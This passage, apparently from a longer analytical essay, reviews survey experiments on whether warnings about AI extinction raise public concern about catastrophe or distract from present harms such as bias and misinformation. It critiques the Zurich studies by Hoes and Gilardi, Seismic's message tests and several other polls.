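The researchers suggest that messages work better when they come from outlets people trust. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News surveys. This may be right, but the items also differed in length, speaker and content. The Fox video, for instance, was about the White House's response to concerns about AI. With 50 people per item, chance alone can produce a gap of about 20 percentage points in the awareness column, so most of the ranking is unreliable.

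Support for restricting AI development also grew. The share who said that AI companies should pause training systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months rose from 24% to 39%, according to the Existential Risk Observatory. Support for a government ban if the companies didn't pause quickly rose from 22% to 35%.

### The trouble with asking twice

Suppose a man puts the chance of extinction by AI at 10%, watches a five-minute video about that risk, and is then asked the same question again. He can easily guess what the researchers are hoping for, and repeating 10% may make it look as if he wasn't paying attention, so he says 15%. The increase may be due to persuasion or just politeness.

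Participants can become more likely to include AI in their list of three events without thinking it more dangerous than before. More than 90% of participants in the first study didn't mention AI or robots at first, so they could add AI the second time but not drop it. Careless or random changes to the list therefore count almost entirely as gains. AI is also an obvious thing to write down right after reading an article about it.

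Without a control group, nobody can say how much of the 6.8-point rise came from the messages and how much from the procedure. If 500 other people had answered the same questions twice, reading about something unrelated in between, and their average estimate had risen from 13.5% to 15.5%, then 2 points of the rise would have come from the procedure and 4.8 from the messages.

*Integrative systematic review of psychodrama psychotherapy research* notes that some methodologists consider single-group, before-and-after studies uninterpretable. That seems too harsh here, since outside events can hardly change people's answers in the few minutes it takes to read an article. Asking the same questions twice isn't necessarily a flaw either. In *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston compared designs across six studies and found that repeated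 questions made the results much more precise while adding "little to no bias". But those experiments compared groups, and the Existential Risk Observatory had only one.

An ordinary control group wouldn't remove the politeness problem completely, because an unrelated text gives readers no hint of the answer the researchers want. Researchers got round this in a later poll by including a fake argument among the real ones. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes how they showed each participant one of eleven short arguments and asked for the probability of disaster before and after. They introduced the fake, like the other ten, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

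Participants rated the fake argument the third most compelling of the eleven. It ranked third from the bottom at raising their estimates, but its results were similar to those of the real arguments, which raised the average estimate by only about 1.3 points. In an early round, where each argument came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. The researchers call the poll "small and scrappy", and with fewer than 50 people per argument it can't rank the arguments reliably. A video with a good speaker may also persuade people more than a short text. Still, the poll gives reason to suspect that the procedure caused part of the 6.8-point rise.

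Researchers still use this before-and-after design. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard talk that Soares gave about his book on extinction by AI. Among the 89 who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure may have raised the later estimates. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did. The newcomers had more to learn from the talk, but they may also have been more willing to defer to the speaker.

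The answers participants gave before reading anything avoid these problems, so they can serve as a small opinion poll. In December 2022, 7% of American participants listed AI among the three most likely causes of extinction. The figure was 12% in April 2023, 15% a year later, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

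A typical round has about 300 people, so chance could explain the rise from 12% to 15% but not the rise from 7% to 34%. The group recruits through Prolific, an online platform whose users tend to be more liberal and better educated than Americans overall, and doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. The trend also can't show what effect the warnings had, because AI improved enormously over the same period.

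### Fear, hope and a mixture of both

Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups in an experiment for her master's dissertation at Oxford. Three groups each read a different article, and the fourth, the control group, read none of them. People gave their views on AI risk only after the reading, so they had no earlier answer to revise.

Roniger wrote the articles herself to keep them comparable. All three explained that AI was advancing quickly and could cause a catastrophe if bad actors misused it or it escaped human control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

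Participants rated the existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fear article raised these ratings the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Among readers of the fear article, 9% chose the top rating, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who chose the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. If the groups were equal in size, about 27 readers of the fear article chose the top rating and about 6 people in the control group did, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. This is better evidence than the before-and-after surveys that a written warning can raise concern about catastrophe, although about nine in ten readers of the fear article chose a rating below the top.

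The fear article might have raised risk ratings further if people had found it more credible. Readers who felt more afraid gave higher risk ratings, but people found the fear article less credible than the others, which lowered ratings. Fear had the larger effect. This part of the analysis is less certain than the comparison between groups, because Roniger randomly assigned the articles but not readers' reactions to them. Someone who already worried about AI would probably find the article both more frightening and more believable.

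The article that raised the most alarm didn't clearly win the most support for regulation. Roniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI in the way that the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Support was higher in all three article groups than in the control group. It was highest after the hope article, though the three article groups didn't differ significantly. She attributes the hope article's slight lead partly to its credibility and partly to readers' greater confidence that regulation would work. Fear-appeal theory predicts something similar, because in that theory a threat persuades best when people believe in the remedy. But the lead may be due to chance.

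The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. People who felt afraid were more likely to support the pause, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to. Older people and women also supported it more.

People who read the fear or hope article reported stronger intentions than the control group to look for more information about AI risks in the next six months and to start a conversation about them. These effects were fairly small, and stated intentions don't show that anyone went on to do either.

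This was Roniger's first study of this kind, and she had one summer to write it. She says that she tested too many things without robust hypotheses and struggled to choose between statistical methods, which left the analysis "a bit of a mess". Some of the smaller findings about which emotion led to which opinion could be false positives, but the rise in perceived risk probably isn't, because it appeared on every measure of existential risk she used. She also had only one article for each tone, and agrees that the articles differed in ways besides tone.

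### Why some people rejected the extinction statement

After the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample of 1,101 people to explain their answers. Its report *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, published that August, sorts the explanations of the 342 who disagreed.

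The most common objection, from 36% of them, was that other problems mattered more. Many mentioned climate change. Others objected to the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and one wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad". Some 23% denied that AI would cause extinction, and 22% thought it wasn't a threat yet. About 9% said humans would keep AI under control, and about 9% pointed to its benefits. Explanations could fall into more than one category.

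People can put other problems first and still worry about AI, and some of these people might support strict rules for it. The share who disagree with the statement is therefore a poor measure of how many people dismiss the risk.

Among people below the median age, 43% put other problems first, compared with 28% of those above it. Rethink Priorities warns that it found this difference while exploring the data, so another study should confirm it. The reasons people gave may also be justifications they thought of afterwards.

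### No measure of concern about present harms

The 36% mostly named climate change, war and pandemics, not biased software or deepfakes, so the figure doesn't clearly support the critics who wanted attention to go to AI's present harms. A few did mention other AI harms: one thought that governments using AI against their own people were a greater danger than a rogue AI, and another said that AI ethics was undervalued. These comments show that people can reject extinction warnings and still worry about how AI is used, but they don't show whether the statement changed how much they worried.

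None of the three projects reported measuring concern about immediate harms. The Existential Risk Observatory's results concern extinction and a pause in AI development. Roniger's risk questions covered existential and other large-scale risks, and Rethink Priorities collected reasons for disagreeing with one sentence about extinction. The projects therefore address only whether warnings raise concern about catastrophe. Roniger could have tested whether warnings reduce worry about present harms by asking all four groups how worried they were about, say, deepfakes or job loss. The University of Zurich describes Hoes and Gilardi's 2025 study as the first to provide systematic data on whether people stay aware of present threats after reading apocalyptic warnings.

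## The Zurich experiments of 2024 and their results

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments in the first half of 2024. They conclude that apocalyptic warnings about AI raise concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms. Their evidence that the warnings raise concern about catastrophe comes only from questions about what AI is capable of. The third experiment provides good evidence that concern about immediate harms does not fall, but the second found a drop in that concern that is hard to dismiss.

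### Five headlines and three questions

In each experiment, three groups each read five news headlines with short introductory texts. One group read only about existential risks from AI, one only about immediate risks, and one only about benefits. A control group read no headlines.

The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same tone. This makes the groups easier to compare, but a restrained version of a doomsday headline may frighten people less than the original.

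The three groups roughly match narratives about AI that Gilardi and four colleagues described later that year in *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to the University of Stuttgart's summary, *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024), these include a warning that future systems could escape human control, a focus on current threats such as deepfakes, and an "effective accelerationist" view that rapid development carries minimal risks and that its benefits outweigh them.

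All participants came from Prolific, in samples balanced for ideology and gender. Nobody could take part in more than one study, so each study is an independent check on the others.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 February 2024 | 21 May 2024 | 13 June 2024 |
| Participants | 3,000 (US) | 1,500 (US) and 1,500 (UK) | 4,800 (US) |
| Hypotheses registered in advance | 18 | 27 | 24 |
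| Main ratings | Capability (1 to 5) | Likelihood and impact (1 to 10) | Capability (1 to 5 and 1 to 10), likelihood and impact (1 to 10) |
| Statements rated per category | One, chosen at random | One, chosen at random | All, in random order |

The categories were existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, participants rated "how likely you think it is AI will cause or be capable of causing" the issue described in a statement.

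Study 2 replaced this capability question with one about how likely outcomes were to occur "within the next ten years" and another about their impact: "How significant would be the impact of each outcome, if it were to occur?" Study 3 used all three questions, partly to replicate the earlier results and partly to test whether people answer the questions differently.

### The ten published effects

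The article reports ten effects of the existential-risk headlines. Each is the difference, in scale points, between the average rating of people who read those headlines and that of the control group.

| Outcome | Study and scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability for existential risks | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 to 0.48 |
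| Capability for existential risks | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 to 0.42 |
| Capability for existential risks | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.01 to 0.61 |
| Capability for immediate risks | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 to 0.31 |
| Capability for immediate risks | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.02 to 0.22 |
| Capability for immediate risks | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 | −0.11 to 0.39 |
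| Impact of immediate risks | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 | −0.71 to −0.13 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 | −0.18 to 0.40 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.03 to 0.69 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 | −0.18 to 0.32 |

The article's text does not include confidence intervals, but they can be estimated from the published P values. In Study 3, for example, the effect on impact was 0.11 with a P value of 0.45, which puts the estimate about 0.755 standard errors from zero. The standard error is therefore about 0.11 / 0.755, or 0.146. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.18 to 0.40.

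Where the article prints P as 0.00, the true value is below 0.005, and the table shows the widest interval consistent with that. The actual intervals are probably narrower. Readers can calculate them exactly from the data and code that the researchers deposited in Harvard Dataverse, a public archive.

### Did the headlines raise fear of catastrophe?

After reading the existential-risk headlines, people thought AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect in Study 1 was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, as if 28 of every 100 readers had moved up one point and the rest hadn't moved. The effect was nearly the same in Study 3, which had new participants, so it is very unlikely to be a fluke.

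The results on the two scales don't contradict each other, though the ten-point result is less precise and has an adjusted P value of 0.25. A rise of 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 5 corresponds to about 0.56 points on a scale from 1 to 10, which falls within the interval for the longer scale.

A belief about what AI can do isn't fear, though. Participants in Studies 2 and 3 also judged how likely existential risks were and how large their impact would be. Those judgments are a little closer to fear, but the article doesn't include coefficients for the headlines' effects on them.

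The adjusted P values fit the Benjamini-Hochberg method, applied to each study separately. Roughly speaking, this method multiplies the smallest P value by the number of tests, the second smallest by half that number, the third smallest by a third of it, and so on.

Study 3 had 24 hypotheses, and one P value of 0.02 became 0.22 after adjustment. This was probably the second-smallest P value in the study. The adjustment would multiply the smallest by 24, the second-smallest by 12 and the third-smallest by 8, turning 0.02 into 0.48, 0.24 or 0.16. Only 0.24 is close enough to 0.22 for the rounding of 0.02 to explain the difference. The smallest P value would then be the one for the rise of 0.25 in AI's perceived capability to cause existential risks.

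If that is right, only one of the 24 hypotheses in Study 3 had a significant result after adjustment. If the 24 included the effects on the likelihood and impact of existential risks, neither of those effects was significant. The headlines may still have changed those answers a little, but only the capability question would then support the claim that the headlines "increase concerns for catastrophic risks".

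Johanna Roniger's 2023 experiment is better evidence on this point, because her participants rated the existential risk from AI itself, and a frightening article raised their ratings. Together, the two projects make it fairly clear that a written warning can make people take catastrophe more seriously, though the size of the effect probably depends on what the warning contains.

### Present harms and the impression of a powerful machine

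The same headlines also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harms. The increase was 0.18 in Study 1 and 0.12 on the same scale in Study 3. Hoes and Gilardi say the evidence was weaker in Study 3 because the adjusted P value rose to 0.22.

The two estimates are close and come from different people. Averaging them, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a rise of about 0.14, with an interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.22. Nobody registered this combined test in advance, but it suggests that the headlines slightly raised how capable people think AI is of causing present harms. Someone who believed in a finite pool of worry would not have expected a rise.

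A higher score for misinformation may not reflect spillover of worry either. A story in which AI destroys humanity also portrays AI as extremely powerful. A reader might conclude that such an AI could also produce a convincing fake video, and raise her score without worrying about misinformation any more than before.

The participants' ratings of benefits could help to settle this. If the extinction headlines also made people think AI was more capable of benefits such as curing diseases, they mostly changed how powerful AI seemed. If only the ratings of harms went up, worry is the better explanation. All three studies asked about benefits, but the article doesn't report how the extinction headlines affected those ratings.

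### The fall in Study 2

The only published result that clearly supports the critics comes from Study 2, in which readers of the existential-risk headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower than the control group did.

The article calls this result a "trend toward decreased impact", since the adjusted P value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold. This is the only P value in the article with three decimal places, and it would be 0.05 if it were rounded like the others.

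The fall in the perceived impact of present harms looks stronger than the word "trend" suggests. Study 2 tested 27 hypotheses, and adjustment raised its other published P value from 0.03 to 0.37. That fits the second-smallest of 27 P values, since 0.03 × 27/2 is about 0.4. The fall in impact would then have the smallest, and dividing its adjusted P value of 0.051 by 27 gives an unadjusted value of about 0.002. So if the researchers adjusted across all 27 hypotheses, this fall was the strongest result in Study 2, and no hypothesis passed the threshold after adjustment.

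It is less clear how much a fall of 0.42 matters. If half a point is the smallest fall that matters, the interval, which runs from 0.13 to 0.71, includes both trivial falls and fairly serious ones.

In the same study, readers of the extinction headlines rated immediate harms 0.36 points more likely than the control group did. This result is weaker, but perceived impact fell while perceived likelihood did not, which looks more like a contrast effect than like one worry displacing another.

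### Why did Study 3 find something different?

Three weeks later, Study 3 repeated the impact question and found a rise of 0.11, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Its interval rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points. The narrower 90% interval, which researchers use for equivalence tests, runs from about −0.13 to 0.35, so the study passes such a test if half a point is the smallest change that matters. For likelihood, the interval also rules out a fall of more than about 0.2.

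The difference between Studies 2 and 3 is probably not due to chance alone. The two estimates are 0.53 points apart, and the standard error of that difference is about √(0.150² + 0.146²), or 0.21, so the gap is about 2.5 standard errors. If the headlines had the same true effect in both studies, a gap at least that large would occur only about 1% of the time. That figure slightly overstates the evidence against chance, because the likelihood results also differ between the studies and this is the larger of the two gaps.

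Nationality is unlikely to explain the whole difference between Studies 2 and 3, although half the participants in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American. If the Americans in Study 2 had reacted like those in Study 3, whose ratings rose by 0.11 points, the British participants' ratings would have had to fall by 0.95 points to produce the average change of −0.42 in Study 2. That fall would be far larger than any other effect in the article.

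Study 3 also had each person rate every statement about immediate harms, whereas in Study 2 each person rated one chosen at random. This change alone shouldn't matter. If half the people rate misinformation and half rate job loss, the average effect should be about the same as when everyone rates both.

But rating all the statements also affects what the control group thinks about. Control participants in Study 3 read no headlines, but they had to rate every statement about existential risks. Suppose that people normally give misinformation an impact of 7.5, and that thinking hard about extinction lowers this to 7.1. In Study 2, the headline group would be at 7.1 and most of the control group would still be near 7.5. In Study 3, the questionnaire would have made the control group think about extinction too, so both groups would be near 7.1. The contrast effect would still exist in Study 3,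 but comparing the groups couldn't reveal it.

This explanation is speculative, partly because participants in Study 2 also rated one existential statement each. But it can be tested, because the statements in Study 3 appeared in random order, so some participants should have rated immediate harms before any statement about extinction. If the headline readers among them rated the impact of immediate harms lower than the control group did, the questionnaire probably masked a contrast effect. If they didn't, the result in Study 2 would look much more like chance.

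### How much weight to give each study

On the impact question, Study 3 seems to have been no more precise than Study 2, although it had 4,800 participants and Study 2 had only 3,000. The standard error was about 0.146 in Study 3, and at most 0.15 and perhaps 0.135 in Study 2.

A standard error of 0.146 is oddly large for a study of this size. If the four groups were equal, each had 1,200 people, and individual answers would need a standard deviation of about 3.6 points to produce that error. The largest possible standard deviation on a scale from 1 to 10 is 4.5, which requires half the people to answer 1 and the other half 10. Real answers are rarely so spread out. Perhaps each participant answered only some of the questions. In any case, each of the ten effects compares only two of the four groups in one study, so it is based on far fewer than 10,800 people.

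The two results on impact therefore deserve about the same weight. Their average is a fall of about 0.16 points, with an interval from roughly −0.36 to 0.04. This interval rules out a fall of half a point but not a third. The average assumes that both studies measured the same effect, which they probably didn't, so the interval is probably too narrow.

Hoes and Gilardi write in their results that they "do not find consistent evidence" that existential-risk narratives distract people, which fairly describes the table above. The article's title says that the narratives "do not distract", a stronger claim than inconsistent results can support. Reading a few headlines now seems unlikely to make people much less concerned about present harms, at least right afterwards, but it is still quite possible that it makes those harms seem slightly less important.

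### Are people more worried about bias than about extinction?

The other main finding is that participants were "much more concerned" with immediate risks than with existential ones. This comes from the level of the ratings in Study 3, not from comparing the groups. Participants thought AI was less capable of causing existential risks than immediate ones, and thought existential risks were less likely.

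People can think extinction is less likely than present harms without worrying about it less, just as someone with a dripping tap and a faint smell of gas in the kitchen would be more certain of the drip but call someone about the gas. AI already produces biased decisions and fake images, so anyone asked whether such things will happen in the next ten years should say yes. Extinction hasn't happened, and even people who fear it may expect it later than that.

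Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate risks and of AI's benefits. Few people can believe that the end of humanity would be no worse than more misinformation. But the question asked how "significant" an outcome would be, so participants may have given a high score to anything that would change society a lot, including good outcomes such as a cure for cancer.

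If so, the impact question is a poor measure of how bad people think a harm is. The fall in Study 2 is then weaker evidence of reduced concern, since people can call misinformation less "significant" without caring less about it. The reassuring result in Study 3 is weaker evidence for the same reason.

### Rankings, petitions and policy

Most critics complain about priorities, which ratings capture poorly, but the researchers also had better measures. Across the three studies they measured 19 outcomes, and several of them are closer to the critics' complaint than capability, likelihood or impact:

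- how participants ranked the outcomes by impact and, in Study 2, by likelihood
- how important they thought other problems in society were
- whether they supported a petition for responsible AI development, and whether they signed it
- whether they supported policies to govern AI
- how they felt about AI

The article's results section covers only capability, likelihood and impact. Results on the other outcomes could strengthen or undermine its conclusion. If people who read about extinction signed the petition more often and still ranked bias near the top, the critics' case would be much weaker. If they ranked bias lower, the critics would have some support, although a ranking can change without any loss of concern. Answers to the question about other problems in society could also show whether extinction headlines make concern about AI as a whole displace concern about something else, such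 as health care.

The ratings can't establish the introduction's claim that immediate harms persist as "top priorities" even when people are confronted with existential threats, and only the rankings come close to establishing it.

The experiments could also show whether attention to immediate risks distracts people from existential ones. One group read only about immediate risks but rated existential risks as well. If their ratings of catastrophe had fallen, campaigners against extinction could have complained that talk of present harms distracts from their cause. The article reports no distraction effect in either direction.

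### Five headlines after a year of warnings

Participants answered the questions right after reading, with no follow-up a week later. *The Day After*, a two-hour film discussed across the country, made Americans think more about nuclear war for only a few weeks. The effect of five headlines may fade within hours. But a newspaper reader may see hundreds of such headlines in a year, and their combined effect could be much larger.

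By February 2024, extinction warnings had been public for most of a year, and many people in the control group must have heard them. The experiments therefore measured the effect of five more headlines on people who already knew about the warnings. If the warnings of 2023 had already made people care less about bias, both groups would have started from that lower level, and comparing them would not show the drop.

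The control group read nothing about AI, so part of any difference from that group may come from reading five alarming headlines about AI, whatever the headlines warned of. Comparing the extinction group with the group that read about immediate risks would avoid this problem. The article charts both groups' average ratings, but its published coefficients don't include that comparison.

The participants were a few thousand Prolific users, ordinary members of the public who mostly had no stake in the argument. A campaigner or official who has worked for years on one kind of risk may react very differently. Some people who fear extinction do treat biased algorithms as a trivial side issue, and some who study bias dismiss extinction as fantasy. Experiments that showed participants five headlines can't explain how people come to hold such views.

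### How people received the study

The press mostly reported the weaker of the two findings. The University of Zurich's press release for the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, leads with the claim that people are more concerned about present risks. In it, Gilardi says participants were "much more worried about present risks", though the published results are about capability, likelihood and impact. Eleven days after publication, SciTechDaily reprinted much of the release under the headline *Today’s AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025), which turned the ratings into a statement about what is scary.

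Hoes gives the most careful version of the result about distraction in the same release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Unlike the article's title, the words "not automatically" allow for the result of Study 2.

Arvind Narayanan, who had criticized the pause letter as a distraction in 2023, responded by writing "I was wrong about the distraction argument". He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, so the study wasn't what persuaded him. He distinguished distraction in individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from distraction among coalitions trying to influence policy. He thinks the second kind hasn't happened either. In his view, people working on catastrophic risks and people working on present harms have often benefited from each other's efforts since President Biden's 2023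 executive order, even though they generally don't want to work together.

A prominent critic publicly gave up the charge, which lends the study some support, but he based his decision on watching policy, not on survey data. Other academics still make the charge about policy. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented social, economic and environmental harms. The review contrasts this with the Zurich result, though both could be true.

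Nobody seems to have published a replication or formal critique of the experiments. An inexpensive new study could settle a good deal by randomly assigning people to rate either one statement or all of them, and by asking them directly how worried they are.

Since the study, people have continued to charge that AI doomsday warnings distract from immediate threats. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was doing so in November 2026, according to *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026).

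## Which AI warnings move people to act? Tests of 2025 and 2026

Since the Zurich experiments, much of the research on AI warnings has come from people who want the public to demand regulation, and most of it tests which messages would win support. The results suggest that Americans find warnings about jobs and children more motivating than warnings about extinction, and that a real incident makes catastrophe more believable. They provide very little evidence about whether extinction warnings lower concern about present harms.

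### Jobs first, extinction last

In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages drawn at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. The aim was to find out which messages would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. This method, which pollsters call maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, stops people from giving every message a high score.

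Trippenbach and colleagues report that messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, those about inequality and mental health scored lower, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

Much of the mental health theme's low score came from one message, which described AI as a good therapist that ended up making its user doubt what was real. Without it, the theme would have scored about average. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly chosen sentence could make a whole subject look unpopular. This could also have happened to existential risk.

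The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the worst theme in every demographic group, but the detailed results show that it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Two of the four researchers work for Seismic, one for the agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want rules that would also reduce the risk of extinction, so they had no obvious reason to make extinction warnings look weak. But they argue for campaigning on everyday concerns rather than extinction, and present the test as validating that argument.

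Warnings about jobs can be apocalyptic too. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticises Blue Rose Research's test of a political advertisement. Blue Rose is a polling firm that works for Democrats, and the script claimed that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of American jobs within five years, a figure that ITIF says has no credible basis. ITIF is a think tank with funding from technology companies, so it has its own reasons to dislike the advertisement. Still, losing three-quarters of all jobs in five years would be closer to economic collapse than to an immediate harm, so a voter moved by that claim would be responding to a predicted catastrophe rather than to a modest present-day worry.

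### What a forced choice can measure

A MaxDiff test measures how messages compare with one another. It can't show whether any of them makes people more or less concerned, or more or less willing to act. Here are three invented cases, in which the numbers are the changes that each message would cause in a person's willingness to act, on a ten-point scale:

| Case | Jobs message | Extinction message | Which one the person picks |
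|---|---|---|---|
| Both messages work well | +3.0 | +2.0 | Jobs |
| Both messages barely work | +0.2 | +0.1 | Jobs |
| The extinction message backfires | +1.0 | −1.0 | Jobs |

A campaigner would want to know which case is true, but the answers would be identical in all three.

The scoring has the same limit, since a negative score means only that a message did worse than its rivals. In its simplest form, a message's score is the number of times people picked it as best, minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the number of times they saw it. Every question produces one best and one worst, so the scores balance out at zero across the whole set. Even if all 18 messages had led people to sign petitions, about half would probably have had negative scores.

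People may also be poor judges of what would move them to act. Choosing a message takes a few seconds, and Seismic didn't check whether anyone signed anything afterwards.

The test offers a small clue about contrast effects. Each question showed four messages drawn at random from 18, so an extinction message would have appeared in about eight of each person's 15 questions. People still picked job loss as more compelling. If thinking about the end of humanity made present harms look trivial, job loss should have done worse. The test could have missed a weaker contrast effect, because it had no comparison group that saw only messages about present harms.

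### Does fear of death explain it?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why extinction warnings fail to mobilise people. The first is terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of their own death defend their self-esteem and worldview, and may dismiss the reminder. The second is that people underestimate exponential growth and so find rapid AI progress unrealistic. The third is the self-reference effect, in which people engage more with information they can connect to their own lives.

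Fear of death does not explain the paper's results well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction would remind most people of death, yet they did better than messages about inequality, which has much less to do with dying. The researchers suggest that worries about global security raised the weapons scores. They may be right, which would mean that current events mattered more than any reluctance to think about death.

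Some of the stories that most interested the public were also about death. In Seismic's focus groups, participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two American teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots. Web searches for "AI suicide" far outnumbered searches for "AI extinction" in August 2025, when newspapers covered Raine's death. A defender of the theory could reply that a stranger's suicide does not remind readers of their own death the way human extinction does. A parent reading about Raine might fear for her child rather than herself.

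The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that terror management affects responses to AI warnings. A simple experiment could test this by having one group read that AI might kill everyone, and another that AI might take permanent control of the world but leave people alive. Both outcomes are existential risks in Bostrom's sense, but only the first involves mass death. If people avoid thinking about death, the second warning should persuade more of them.

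The self-reference effect explains the results better, since most people have a job or know a child, but some results remain odd. People over 65 with adult children responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, although many of them must have retired. People without children ranked the children theme second, perhaps because they were thinking about relatives or society in general.

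A simpler explanation is that many people don't believe AI will cause extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues cite surveys in which both experts and the public consider catastrophe unlikely. People who think a disaster won't happen have little reason to write to a politician about it, whether or not it would kill them.

### An audience that came to hear about extinction

The researchers give "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as an example of a message that most people are likely to dismiss. It is the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the subject of Soares's Harvard talk on 11 March 2026. Besides the rise of about six points in the average risk estimate, Kestin and Soares report these changes among the 89 people who answered both surveys:

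| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the risk | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |
| Confidence in their own estimate, from 1 to 5 | 2.72 | 3.02 |

The risk question covered both extinction and a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that AI companies would go largely unimpeded. The median seems to jump because people chose from seven ranges, several of them 20 points wide, and the middle response moved up one range. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their estimate, 29 raised it and six lowered it. The rise in strong agreement amounts to about 11 people.

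The audience was unusual. Before Soares spoke, the typical person in the room put the risk at about 50%. AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question in a 2023 survey, which did not include the assumption about unimpeded companies. About 70% of American voters agreed with the priority statement in a 2023 poll, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024.

The event, which about 180 people attended, shows that a blunt extinction message doesn't drive everyone away. But people who dislike thinking about death could have stayed at home, and those who filled in both surveys may have been the keenest attendees.

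Soares has a direct interest in the result because he gave the talk, co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI. Greg Kestin, his co-author on the study, who teaches physics at Harvard, put counterarguments to him for much of the 35-minute conversation, so the audience heard more than a warning. The survey had no questions about bias, job loss or what people planned to do.

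### Doomsday reading for people who didn't choose it

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, avoided the problem of a self-selected audience. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions. To check that a text could change opinions at all in a single sitting, they added a "Doomsday" group, which read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. One excerpt compared AI's potential power with that of nuclear weapons.

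The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific between January and May 2026 and randomly assigned them to the texts. In the Doomsday group, 97 people passed a reading test and answered questions before and after reading the text.

Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors. A factor of 10 in favour of a change means that the data are ten times as likely if opinions changed as if they didn't. After the Doomsday reading, people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively (a factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and were less confident that testing can make AI safe (about 37).

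Their expectations about AI replacing human work didn't shift, with a Bayes factor of 7 in favour of no change. This is mild evidence against the distraction hypothesis, but the questions covered only whether AI would match doctors and teachers, whether people would prefer it to them, and whether it would replace experts and human contact. People can expect all of this without worrying about it, so the result shows little about concern over job loss.

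The evidence on loss of human control, the subject closest to catastrophe, was inconclusive. A frightening text may have changed people's general attitude to AI more than their belief in any particular disaster, or 97 people may have been too few to detect a change.

The questions about control and safety testing also differed before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order. If the later questions about testing were harder to answer optimistically, confidence would have appeared to fall even without the articles. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times, so that result is more trustworthy.

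In their analysis of the Doomsday group, the researchers examined only changes within that group. Four other groups had read neutral descriptions of AI, and comparing their changes with those in the Doomsday group would remove much of the doubt. The researchers have published the data needed for this comparison. They had public funding from the United States and South Korea and no evident stake in the dispute over extinction warnings.

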